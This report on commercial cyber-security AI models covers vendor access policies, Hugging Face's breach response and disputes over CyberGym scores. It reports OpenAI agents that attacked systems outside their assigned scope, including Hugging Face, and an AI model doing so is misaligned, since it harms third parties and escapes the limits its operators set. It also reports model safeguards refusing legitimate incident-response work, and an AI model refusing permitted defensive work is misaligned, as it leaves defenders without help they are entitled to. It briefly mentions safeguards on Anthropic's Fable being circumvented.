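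OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they might block legitimate defensive work, and even long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A company that has not applied for access before an attack may therefore be worse off with Astra than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's underlying model is stronger.

On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra offered through Daybreak. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, and Riley (2026) makes the same point in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. The training is meant to reduce a danger that vetting users cannot. Even when a trustworthy user gives a permissive model a proper assignment, the model may attack something outside it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

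### Microsoft's narrower choice

Microsoft offers MAI-Cyber-1-Flash only through a private preview on its cloud, to customers who already use MDASH and pass a review. It treats any use outside defensive work in MDASH as out of scope.

Approval to use the model does not loosen its safeguards. Microsoft warns that they may intervene more often when a request is ambiguous, lacks context or resembles harmful activity, even if the user has "a legitimate defensive goal". It was cautious because this was its first security model, and says it may relax the safeguards as it learns how the model behaves.

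| | OpenAI's Daybreak | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the company vets | Individuals and organisations that apply | Selected MDASH customers |
| What the model will do | More at each level, up to building attacks for authorised tests | Find, assess and patch flaws in code, with caution about unclear requests |
| Where it runs | OpenAI's services and partners' security products | Inside MDASH |
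| Who watches | OpenAI, by monitoring accounts and, since Astra, the model's reasoning and actions | Microsoft, through controls built into MDASH |

OpenAI's design depends on vetting applicants well. If OpenAI approves the wrong person for Daybreak Red, that person gets a model that will build attacks on request. Microsoft's design depends less on vetting, because MDASH sets most of the model's tasks. Someone who got into an MDASH account would have a powerful code scanner, which is still dangerous, but not a general hacking assistant. However, approved customers also can't use the model for the many security jobs that don't involve scanning code.

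Microsoft defends its choice by arguing that models with reduced guardrails carry a greater risk of misuse and accidental harm. The description fits OpenAI's Cyber models, though Microsoft doesn't name any. Yet Microsoft itself has found GPT-5.5-Cyber useful, since it solved some tasks that MDASH had missed in June.

Neither company lets customers run these models on their own machines, which is what Hugging Face ended up needing.

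### The requests that Hugging Face could not get answered

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a combination of alerts in its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort them. Its staff then had to find out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of which were decoys. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from distraction.

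To do this, the agents had to read records of the attack, including the intruder's commands, the code it used to exploit flaws and traces of how it controlled the machines. When Hugging Face sent this material to commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face concluded that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face did not name the models at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they had "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had reason to be strict, because in June the US government had blocked distribution of Fable after receiving reports that someone had got round its safeguards on hacking.

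Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. It ran the model on its own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it had to leave the company. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face said it would usually take days.

Some accounts give GLM 5.2 a larger role. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had used it to detect the breach as well as respond to it, and Amir wrote that the company "ended up defending itself" with the model. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions GLM 5.2 only when describing the log analysis. It does not report how much time the company lost to the refusals, or that the intruder did any more damage because of them.

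The episode soon became an argument about American policy. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones "handle without issue". Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face was milder in its disclosure, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

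### Would vetting in advance have helped?

Hugging Face already had access to Opus and Fable, but it had trouble using them because their safeguards reacted to the text of its requests, regardless of who sent them. Amir concluded that the industry's answer to dangerous models is "narrower distribution", and that Hugging Face, the one documented defender in urgent need, had reached for "a model nobody had gated". This conflates limits on who can access a model with limits on which requests it will answer.

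Vetting is one way to supply that missing information. Trusted Access for Cyber had existed for five months when the attack began, and since at least May OpenAI had offered vetted users a version of GPT-5.5 for analysing malware. Hugging Face was evidently not a member at the time, because OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had added the company to the programme. If Hugging Face had joined in the spring, it might not have needed GLM 5.2.

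It might still have been blocked. OpenAI continued to block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems for users at that level, and Hugging Face's log recorded many instances of both. A classifier could have wrongly flagged a record of such commands as a request to run them.

Confidentiality was another obstacle. Some customers use OpenAI's models with zero data retention, which prevents the company from keeping their data. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI might limit this option for its more permissive models because it wants to see how people use them. But an incident responder needs the data not to be kept, since the log may contain working passwords. Hugging Face would have sent its evidence to the company whose models had attacked it, though neither company knew that yet.

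OpenAI's approval would also not have applied to Anthropic's models. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Alex Goller, of the security company Illumio, as saying that Daybreak Blue "fixes the gap" that Hugging Face's staff encountered. It may do so for defenders who join before an attack and use OpenAI's models. Others will still need approval from each developer whose models they rely on, or a model they can run themselves. Hugging Face recommends having one tested and ready, but a small company may not have the hardware or staff to run it.

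Amir's evidence was a single emergency, but the complaint is much more common. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards block some legitimate work. So there is good evidence that refusals hinder defenders, but much less that they leave companies helpless during an attack.

### Could Microsoft's model refuse in the same way?

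Hugging Face's log would probably have triggered Microsoft's safeguards, because thousands of attack commands sent with little explanation are ambiguous and closely resemble harmful activity. But an approved customer in Hugging Face's position would probably not have used MDASH to analyze the log, because MDASH looks for flaws in code and does not reconstruct break-ins. Perception's investigation agent is closer to what the company needed, though Perception was not open to the public in July.

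MAI-Cyber-1-Flash might not have been good enough at defensive work anyway. On CyberSecEval4, which tests defensive skills, it scored 0.33 for analysing malware and 0.553 for interpreting threat reports. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the failures were refusals.

Excessive caution would be harder to notice inside MDASH than in a chatbot. A chatbot user sees the refusal and can rephrase the request or try another model. If one of MDASH's agents declined to examine a suspicious function, the customer might receive a report with one flaw missing. MDASH could avoid this by passing refused tasks to GPT-5.4, at a higher cost, but Microsoft does not explain in its model card what happens to them.

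MDASH scored 95.95% on CyberGym, up from 88.4% in May, with the small model handling most of the tasks. This is somewhat reassuring because the benchmark requires inputs that trigger flaws in real programs, so frequent refusals should have lowered the score unless GPT-5.4 made up for them. Customers' private code could still cause more refusals than the well-known open-source projects in the benchmark.

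### What restriction protects

The July incident supports the case for safeguards, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the usual ones. OpenAI later tested the safeguards used on its public products and believes they would have prevented the attack.

Vetted access also gives defenders time. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could give an intruder more control of a machine. If criminals had found them first, every one would have been a zero-day. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports that a project to protect open-source software had identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of those patches, less than a quarter of the number of issues, though some of the issues may turn out not to be real.

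This head start lasts only until unrestricted models can do the same work, which happens sooner for some tasks than for others. GLM 5.2 could already analyse an attack log in July, so refusing that task delayed a defender without hindering attackers. Sacks was right about that kind of task, but building attacks was different. In the ExploitGym study, GLM-5.1, an earlier version of Z.ai's model, solved far fewer tasks than GPT-5.5. A criminal who could not use GPT-5.5 to build attacks would have lost a lot of capability by switching to GLM-5.1.

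The best policy would therefore be to let models analyse attacks for almost anyone but build them only for people the developer has vetted. This is hard to enforce with classifiers because the same malicious code appears in both kinds of request, so developers will probably keep requiring vetting for some defensive work too. To reach more defenders before they are attacked, OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, who must first register their interest. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Microsoft's model card describes a faster route for a company that applies while an intruder is already in its systems.

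## Did Microsoft's system outscore its rivals?

Microsoft's MDASH probably outscored its rivals, but by much less than Microsoft advertised. In its launch posts, the company put MDASH 12 points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym. That lead came from a score that counts a crash from any flaw, while CyberGym's own rule counts only the flaw described in each task. On the stricter scores that Microsoft published in August, the lead falls to 6.6 or 2.5 points. By then, at least two other systems had overtaken MDASH.

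### What a CyberGym task involves

The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of random inputs and records the ones that cause errors. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark from 1,507 flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 projects.

For each task, the system receives a short description of a flaw in a program, the source code from just before the fix and a working copy of the program. The median description is 24 words long, and the median project has about 387,000 lines of code. The system must produce an input, such as a malformed image file, that triggers the flaw. It can submit an input, see how the program responds and try again.

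In one example, the description included the name of a function that reads a type of animated image and the condition that triggered the flaw, which was a block of the file shorter than five bytes. The agent found the function in the code and a sample image among the project's test files. It then built its own file with a block that was too short, but nothing happened. When it added a single empty byte, the program read beyond the memory set aside for the data and crashed.

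Memory errors often go unnoticed, so CyberGym builds each program with extra checks, called sanitizers, that stop it when it misuses memory. To pass, the input must crash the version from before the fix but not the fixed version. An input that crashes both has usually triggered a different flaw, since the fix removed the one in the description.

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, and its leaderboard uses Level 1, in which the system gets a description of each flaw. Without the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. With it, Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the main 2025 comparison, reproduced 17.9%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst.

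The benchmark covers memory errors in programs written mostly in C and C++. These errors are common and dangerous, but a high score is no evidence that a system can find other security flaws, such as a faulty login page or an account with too many permissions.

### The launch chart

Microsoft's chart compared MDASH with four rivals.

| System | Reported score | What Microsoft compared |
|---|---|---|
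| MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% | A harness with two named models |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | An OpenAI model |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | An Anthropic model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | An OpenAI model |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 83.2% | A Google model inside CodeMender, Google's harness |

The rivals' figures here come from CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Microsoft's text description of the chart gives a range of 83.2% to 85.6% for the four rivals but not each rival's score. Axios put both Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber at about 83%.

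The CBINEWS figures fit the other evidence better. Microsoft claimed a 12-point lead over Mythos, and 95.95 minus 83.8 is 12.15. A table that the security company TrendAI published in August also lists Mythos 5 at 83.8%.

### Three ways to count a success

On 13 August Microsoft added a clarification to its launch post, in which Suleyman and Gallot had originally described the 96% as "+12 pt above Mythos". Microsoft removed that phrase, identified the 96% as an any-crash score and now claims only that MDASH "outperforms Mythos on the CyberGym leaderboard". It made similar changes to its post on Project Perception. The launch post still includes the chart showing the 95.95% bar beside the rivals' scores.

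The clarification defines three measures. The last column converts each score into tasks.

| Measure | What counts as a success | MDASH's score | Tasks out of 1,507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-crash | An input crashes the program through any flaw | 95.95% | About 1,446 |
| Target (any-of) | At least one input triggers the listed flaw | 90.4% | About 1,362 |
| Final-submission | The one input the system chooses triggers the listed flaw | 86.3% | About 1,301 |

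An invented task shows how the measures can give different results. A music player has a flaw that lets a song title longer than 255 characters overrun the memory reserved for it. The system tries three files.

1. A file with a 200-character title plays normally on both versions of the program.
2. A file that gives the song's length as minus one second crashes both versions.
3. A file with a 300-character title has a formatting error, so both versions reject it without crashing.

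The system submits the file with the negative length, because nothing else caused a crash. The task counts as a success on the any-crash measure but fails on the other two, because the crash came from a different flaw that the developers' fix did not address.

If the system had formatted the 300-character title correctly, that file would have crashed only the old version, so the task would also have passed the any-of measure. But if the system had still chosen the file with the negative length as its answer, it would have failed on final submission.

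If all of Microsoft's scores came from the same run, MDASH crashed the program in about 84 tasks without ever hitting the listed flaw. In about 61 more, it hit the listed flaw but its final choice earned no credit. In some of those 61 tasks, the final choice may not have been a bad one, because Microsoft says it filtered out doubtful crashes that CyberGym's scorer might wrongly accept.

The any-crash score has some value, because customers use MDASH to find flaws that nobody has described. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed the fixed versions of programs. Only 35 of these still crashed the latest versions, and after removing duplicates the researchers counted nine zero-days. Most unlisted crashes in CyberGym's old code are therefore unlikely to be new discoveries.

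Scoring the final submission is closer to testing a different task, checking whether a particular report is true. A security team that receives a report of a flaw involving long song titles needs to know whether that flaw exists, and a crash caused by a negative length would mislead the team. Either measure can be useful, but a ranking has to apply the same one to every system.

### What remains of the 12-point lead

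Microsoft's clarification covers only its own scores. CyberGym's published rule requires a system to reproduce the listed flaw, so the rivals' scores probably do too. In May, Wang and colleagues counted a task as solved on the benchmark's website if any one trial reproduced that flaw. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the earlier Mythos Preview was scored on the full set of tasks with one trial per task ("pass@1"). That does not settle how Anthropic scored Mythos 5, or whether the system had to pick a single answer at the end of its trial.

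MDASH's lead over Mythos 5 depends on how Mythos 5's 83.8% was scored. If a task counted as solved when any attempt hit the listed flaw, MDASH's comparable score is 90.4%, a lead of 6.6 points, or about 99 tasks. If Mythos 5 had to choose one answer, MDASH's comparable score is 86.3%, a lead of 2.5 points, or about 38 tasks. Microsoft's figures at launch implied a lead of about 183 tasks, which would hold only if Mythos 5's score also counted any crash. That is unlikely because the same 83.8% appears in TrendAI's copy of the leaderboard.

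OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, not Mythos 5, was the strongest rival on the chart, at 85.6%. Against OpenAI's model, Microsoft's lead shrinks from 10.35 points to 4.8 on the any-of measure and 0.7 (about 11 tasks) on final submission, again assuming that the measures match.

Chance could easily produce a gap that small. If the tasks were a random sample of such flaws, the standard error of a score near 86%, which is a measure of how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, would be:

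√(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 1,507) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 points

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores of this size is about 1.3 points. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber is well within that range, and the 2.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is borderline. A lead of 6.6 points would be hard to explain by chance. This calculation is rough, partly because it treats the scores as independent even though the systems attempted the same tasks, which usually makes a comparison more precise.

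So MDASH probably did beat all four rivals, but its lead over OpenAI's specialised model may have been too small to matter.

### A harness against a single model

Three of the four rivals on the chart are single models, each using some basic software to run programs and submit inputs. MDASH is a large harness that combines models, so its score cannot show that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a better model than Mythos 5. Microsoft's model card gives no CyberGym score for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone.

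The harness can make a large difference to a model's score. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark from the same research group at Berkeley, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses with the same limits on time and money. The model completed 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. OpenHands used up its budget sooner because it tended to read whole files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines.

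Combining systems also raises scores. In the 2025 experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best of eleven models solved 17.9% of tasks, while all eleven together solved 27.2%. Four harnesses, all running GPT-4.1, together solved nearly twice as many tasks as the best one alone. This gain counts in full under the any-of measure, where one success among many attempts is enough. A system like MDASH benefits less under the final-submission measure, because it must decide which of its more than 100 agents' answers to trust.

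Comparing a harness with a model is reasonable for a customer choosing what to buy, since MDASH comes as a whole, but it is a poor way to find out who has built the best model. A cleaner test would put Mythos 5 into MDASH in place of Microsoft's model, or run both models in the same simple harness. Researchers also have trouble making like-for-like comparisons. TrustList and other directories can only repeat developers' figures, and even *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a technical paper on training cyber models, runs open models in one common set-up but takes closed models' scores from their developers.

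The choice of measure may also affect Microsoft's comparison of the July result with MDASH's 88.4% in May. *CyberGym Benchmark*, a page on a personal wiki, lists the May result beside 83.1% for Mythos Preview, which it labels a "raw model", so comparisons between harnesses and models predate MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

The model card does not specify the measure behind the May score. If it counted listed flaws, as the leaderboard did that month, the comparable figure for the new version is 90.4%, and the improvement is 2 points instead of about 7.5. MDASH scored 96.5% in June without the new model. If that score counted listed flaws, the new version scored about 6 points lower.

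### The leaderboard after the launch

Two days after the launch, Suleyman wrote in a post for Microsoft AI that the system had "landed at No.1" on CyberGym. The Chinese security company Sangfor posted a higher score, 93.2%, on 8 August. On 13 August, the day of Microsoft's clarification, Chinese state television reported that Whitzard, an agent from Fudan University, ranked second with 91.2%, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). With Sangfor first and Whitzard second, MDASH could have ranked no higher than third.

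TrendAI's table shows selected places on the leaderboard later that month.

| Rank | System | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AESIR | TrendAI | 97.0% |
| 2 | Sangfor AI | Sangfor | 93.2% |
| 3 | Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2% |
| 4 | MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0% |
| 5 | Wiz Atlas | Wiz | 90.9% |
| 6 | DoGNAVY | DARKNAVY | 90.8% |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| 12 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |

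The 91.0% score for MDASH conflicts with the 86.3% that Microsoft stated as its leaderboard score. Microsoft may have submitted a new result after 13 August, or TrendAI may have copied a score based on a different measure. The 91.0% is close to Microsoft's any-of score of 90.4%, but that could be a coincidence. If the 91.0% is correct, MDASH leads Mythos 5 by 7.2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.5.

The table also shows MDASH well ahead of the best-known single models, as Microsoft's launch chart had claimed. But systems from Sangfor, Fudan, Wiz and DARKNAVY all scored higher than MDASH or within about two points of it, and the launch chart included none of them.

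Claims to first place soon conflicted. TrendAI (2026) announced its 97% on 26 August. Nine days later the Israeli company Dream (2026) announced that its system, Hero, had scored 96.6%, which it called "the highest score ever recorded" on CyberGym. The two claims cannot both be true of the same measure, although the scores are only about six tasks apart.

At this level, the benchmark may no longer separate good systems from slightly better ones. depthfirst argues that some of the remaining failures are faults in the test, such as a description that does not match the fix, and thinks a gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work. The company has built its own internal test, so it has some interest in saying so, but CyberGym's creators provide supporting evidence. People who checked 300 of the tasks found that the automatic filter for clear descriptions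 was right in 96% of cases. If the other 4% is typical, about 60 tasks have descriptions that are vague or cover more than one fix, which is more than the 38 tasks that may separate MDASH from Mythos 5.

### MAI Cyber 2 Flash and the harder test

depthfirst recommends moving to CyberGym-E2E, and Microsoft used that benchmark in November for its next security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash. The name stands for "end-to-end". The system gets a program's code and the tools to build it, but no description of a flaw. It has to find one, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. Shi and colleagues built 920 such tasks from 139 projects, and a system succeeds if it passes three checks:

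1. Its input crashes the original program.
2. Its patch stops that crash.
3. The patched program still passes the developers' own tests.

A fourth check records whether the patch stops the flaw the researchers had in mind. It doesn't affect the main score, because a system that repairs some other real flaw has still done its task. GPT-5.4, the general model inside MDASH, passed the three main checks in 65.9% of tasks but all four in only 22.2%. The main score on CyberGym-E2E therefore resembles the any-crash score, except that it also requires a working repair. That is fair here, because the same rule applies to every system and nobody tells them which flaw to look for.

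Finding flaws was much harder than fixing them. When the researchers supplied an input that triggered the flaw, GPT-5.4 produced a working patch in 87.1% of tasks. A few models' patches passed even though they only blocked the crash where it appeared and left the underlying mistake in place.

According to TrustList, Microsoft reported that MAI Cyber 2 Flash completed 92.3% of CyberGym-E2E tasks, against 91.5% for a larger rival that TrustList does not name. Based on TrustList's summary of Microsoft's footnotes, the result is closer to a tie than a win.

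Microsoft started with 905 tasks and rightly excluded 92 that overlapped with the model's training data, since the model could have learned the answers to those tasks in training. A lead of 0.8 points on the remaining 813 tasks is a difference of six or seven tasks.

It also raises the question of whether the July score included tasks the model had trained on. CyberGym draws on the same Google service as CyberGym-E2E, but Microsoft's model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash does not mention excluding any tasks. If a tenth of CyberGym had overlapped with that model's training data, about 150 tasks would be affected, though nothing shows that this happened. Both Berkeley papers report that models did not do significantly better on flaws made public before their training ended. But those tests involved general models that might have read about a flaw, which is probably less help than practising on it.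 Microsoft could settle the matter by publishing the same footnote for its first model.

According to the other footnote, the rival had half the reasoning budget of Microsoft's model. This budget limits how much a model may think before it answers. Budgets can change scores on this benchmark by far more than 0.8 points. When Shi and colleagues removed a limit of $10 per task, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 37.9% to 62.6%. The rival might have scored higher than Microsoft's model with an equal budget, although scores above 90% leave less room to improve.

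Microsoft has a stronger case on cost. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), its announcement of the November models, reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash cost less than 2% as much per task as its larger rival. The list prices make this plausible. Microsoft's model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, while the rival costs $10 and $50. At a hundredth of the price per token, Microsoft's model could use nearly twice as many tokens and still cost less than 2% as much. These are the costs of running the test, though, and customers' costs may differ.

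Microsoft also compared the new model with another security model on the WebExploitBench benchmark, this time giving both the same reasoning budget. MAI Cyber 2 Flash scored 40.4% and the other model scored 38.4%.

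## How did the press place Microsoft among other makers of cyber models?

Most reports on the launch repeated Microsoft's claim that it had beaten Anthropic's Mythos, often citing a 12-point margin. Some emphasized the competition, while others focused on the price, the OpenAI model inside the product or the recent break-in at Hugging Face. Several compared Microsoft's products with products of a different kind, and one misreported the availability of OpenAI's main model.

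### The comparisons that reporters drew

Axios described a race to help defenders keep up with attackers, in which Microsoft followed Google and Cisco by about a week. CyberScoop's *Microsoft debuts AI cybersecurity offerings as competition heats up* named OpenAI and Anthropic as earlier entrants and cautioned that the most dire warnings about attackers using AI had not yet come true. The Next Web's *Microsoft built an agentic security system* (2026) presented the race as one between Microsoft and Anthropic, calling the launch a deliberate "competitive shot at Anthropic".

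The press covered that rivalry before the launch. On 17 July, *Microsoft's 'Project Perception' Could Challenge Anthropic's Mythos in AI Security* (Curry, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft was preparing a much cheaper alternative to Mythos. According to the report, Perception would combine models from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten days later, the combination that Microsoft promoted for MDASH included no Anthropic model.

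Other outlets focused on price. Quartz reported the score and the saving in one sentence. In *Microsoft launches MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, Project Perception*, Constellation Research concluded more broadly that security products need several models and that Microsoft is building its own to depend less on expensive ones.

Microsoft's price advantage has held up better than its lead on CyberGym. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company now charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its latest Mythos model, 80 times the list price of MAI Cyber 2 Flash, Microsoft's November model. But customers may not receive the whole saving, because their bill depends on how Microsoft prices its "Security Compute Units", the units in which it charges for use of Perception, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity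 model* (2026).

The Decoder looked at the same mixture of models as Constellation Research and emphasised Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. It wrote that the arrangement suited Microsoft's new role of coordinating other companies' models, a role that had also made Microsoft an advocate of open-weight models. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash does not reflect that advocacy, since customers can't download it.

The July incident influenced other reports. Amir asked in TechRadar's headline whether Microsoft could avoid OpenAI's mistakes, and The New York Times, as cited by GeekWire, reported that Microsoft had not given the model to independent testers before release. Forrester, a research firm, used the incident to advise customers setting up Perception to limit each agent's permissions separately and record what the agents do, because one agent's mistake can spread to others.

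GeekWire also made a comparison that favoured Microsoft's competitors. It wrote that rivals had been "more cautious, under government restrictions".

### What Anthropic, Google and Cisco offered

Mythos is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it in April as Claude Mythos Preview, having at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). It gave early access through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain widely used software and infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among the partners. Cisco was also a competitor in the race that Axios described.

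On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to those who already had Mythos Preview. US export controls then interrupted access to both models. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval.

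Access to the newest version, Mythos 5.2, is still restricted, but security teams can now apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic stores users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Customers in the program whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data can keep those terms for this model, which would matter to a company in Hugging Face's position.

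Google's offer was closer to Microsoft's. On 21 July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a relatively small model trained to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. The model works inside CodeMender, Google's harness for securing code. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) argued that a cheap model can be better for this work than an expensive one because its low price lets a harness run it many times, and each run may explore a different path through the code. In Google's own test on Chrome's V8 engine, each model had the same number of runs. Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed issues, the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by then an older model, found 36.

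Google said governments and trusted partners would get Flash Cyber "soon", so even they may not have had it when Microsoft launched MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Selected business customers could try CodeMender with Google's public models, but only for testing and evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

Google has since widened access. On 2 September, Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that any Google Cloud customer could use CodeMender with public models. The successor model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, is available through a restricted programme called Fairwind, which had more than 650 partners at launch. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only some partners get the cyber models. Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record, and partners may give access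 only to their own security staff.

Cisco took almost the opposite approach to access when it released two small open-weight models, Antares-350M and Antares-1B, also on 21 July. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face. *Cisco Launches Antares* (McCann, 2026) reported that a third, Antares-3B, was on the way. The models do a narrower job than Microsoft's or Google's, and could not have analysed Hugging Face's attack logs in July. Given a public description of a known type of flaw, they look for the files in a company's code where it is likely to be, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026). Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) pointed out that a company can run them repeatedly at low cost, without sending its code to an outside AI provider.

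The table compares these products with Microsoft's and OpenAI's.

| Developer | Product and kind | Who could use it in late July 2026 | Who can use it, or its successor, in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash (model) | Approved MDASH customers | Approved MDASH customers, with MAI Cyber 2 Flash due to replace it for eligible customers in mid-December |
| Microsoft | MDASH (harness) | Customers in the preview | Also US agencies, through Azure Government |
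| Microsoft | Perception (service) | Not yet open to the public | Microsoft's security customers, though some features remain in preview |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (general model) | The public | Paying customers, for its successor GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber (model) | Vetted defenders | Approved Daybreak members, for its successor GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 (general model) | A limited set of approved organisations | Vetted organisations, for its successor Mythos 5.2 |
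| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (model) | Google, with governments and trusted partners to follow | Some Fairwind partners, for its successor Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Google | CodeMender (harness) | Selected business customers, for testing only | Any Google Cloud customer, with public models |
| Cisco | Antares-350M and Antares-1B (open-weight models) | Anyone | Anyone |

Microsoft extended MDASH to US agencies in September, as Phillips (2026), in *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*, announced.

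### Comparisons between unlike products

The press most often compared MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with Mythos 5, but this was one of the least exact comparisons, because the 96% score belonged to MDASH as a whole and not to the model. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model* reported in its summary line that the model itself topped Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, but distinguished the model from MDASH in the body of the article. The Next Web credited the 96% to Microsoft's model inside MDASH and did not mention GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that had contributed to the score.

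Curry compared Perception with Mythos even more loosely. He wrote that Perception would work "similarly to Anthropic's Mythos", but Perception is a service, and Mythos is a model that such a service could use. Curry also reported that Microsoft planned to include Anthropic's models in Perception, so a customer who buys Perception might also be paying for Mythos.

Cisco's models were also hard to compare with Microsoft's. Axios called Cisco's announcement "similar" to Microsoft's, and both companies were promoting cheaper code scanning. But Antares helps a company find places where a known kind of flaw may be present, while MDASH also tries to prove and repair flaws that nobody has reported, so success at one job would not show that a product was good at the other.

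Google's system was the closest match for MDASH on Microsoft's chart, because both put a small security model inside a harness. But MDASH could also use a stronger general model, while Google called Flash Cyber up to five times in its test. Google combined those calls into one final report, so the best score to compare is probably the 86.3% that MDASH earned when it had to choose a single answer. On that basis Microsoft led Google by about 3 points, not 13. SiliconANGLE and Constellation Research mentioned Google's launch, but neither compared the two designs.

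Forrester made the most useful comparison for Perception, pointing out that the security company Wiz already sold red, blue and green agents that customers could coordinate. Forrester thought Microsoft's advantage lay in how closely its agents worked together. Customers can test that, whereas a CyberGym score for MDASH gives them nothing to test because CyberGym involves no work on a live network.

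### Were Microsoft's rivals more cautious?

GeekWire wrote on 27 July that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the four systems in Microsoft's chart, "are limited to small groups of government-approved customers". This was out of date for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing to the public on 9 July after a limited preview.

GeekWire was broadly right about Mythos 5. Anthropic's own record confirms that access was limited and that the government had approved the model's return, but it does not show whether officials approved each customer. Government pressure was only part of the reason for the restriction, because Anthropic had chosen to limit Mythos 5 to a small group when it launched the model in June.

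GPT-5.5-Cyber and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, both on the chart, would have been better examples, because OpenAI and Google had restricted them by choice. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of the four rival systems that the public could use.

However, the contrast with Microsoft fails even with a different example, because Microsoft had restricted its own model at least as tightly, as GeekWire partly reported. The claim is more accurate for services than for models, since Microsoft was about to open a public preview of Perception while Google was still limiting CodeMender to evaluation. But Perception's preview left repairs to people, so wider access did not mean that Microsoft was letting agents act freely on customers' networks.

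### How reporters handled the score

Most outlets, including SecurityWeek, SiliconANGLE, Quartz, GeekWire and Axios, attributed the 96% score to Microsoft. Amir did so most plainly, and Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils Project Perception and New AI Cyber Model for Enterprise Security* called the results "Microsoft's own benchmark claims". But The Next Web stated the win over Mythos as fact in its subheading, and Constellation Research also repeated it without attribution.

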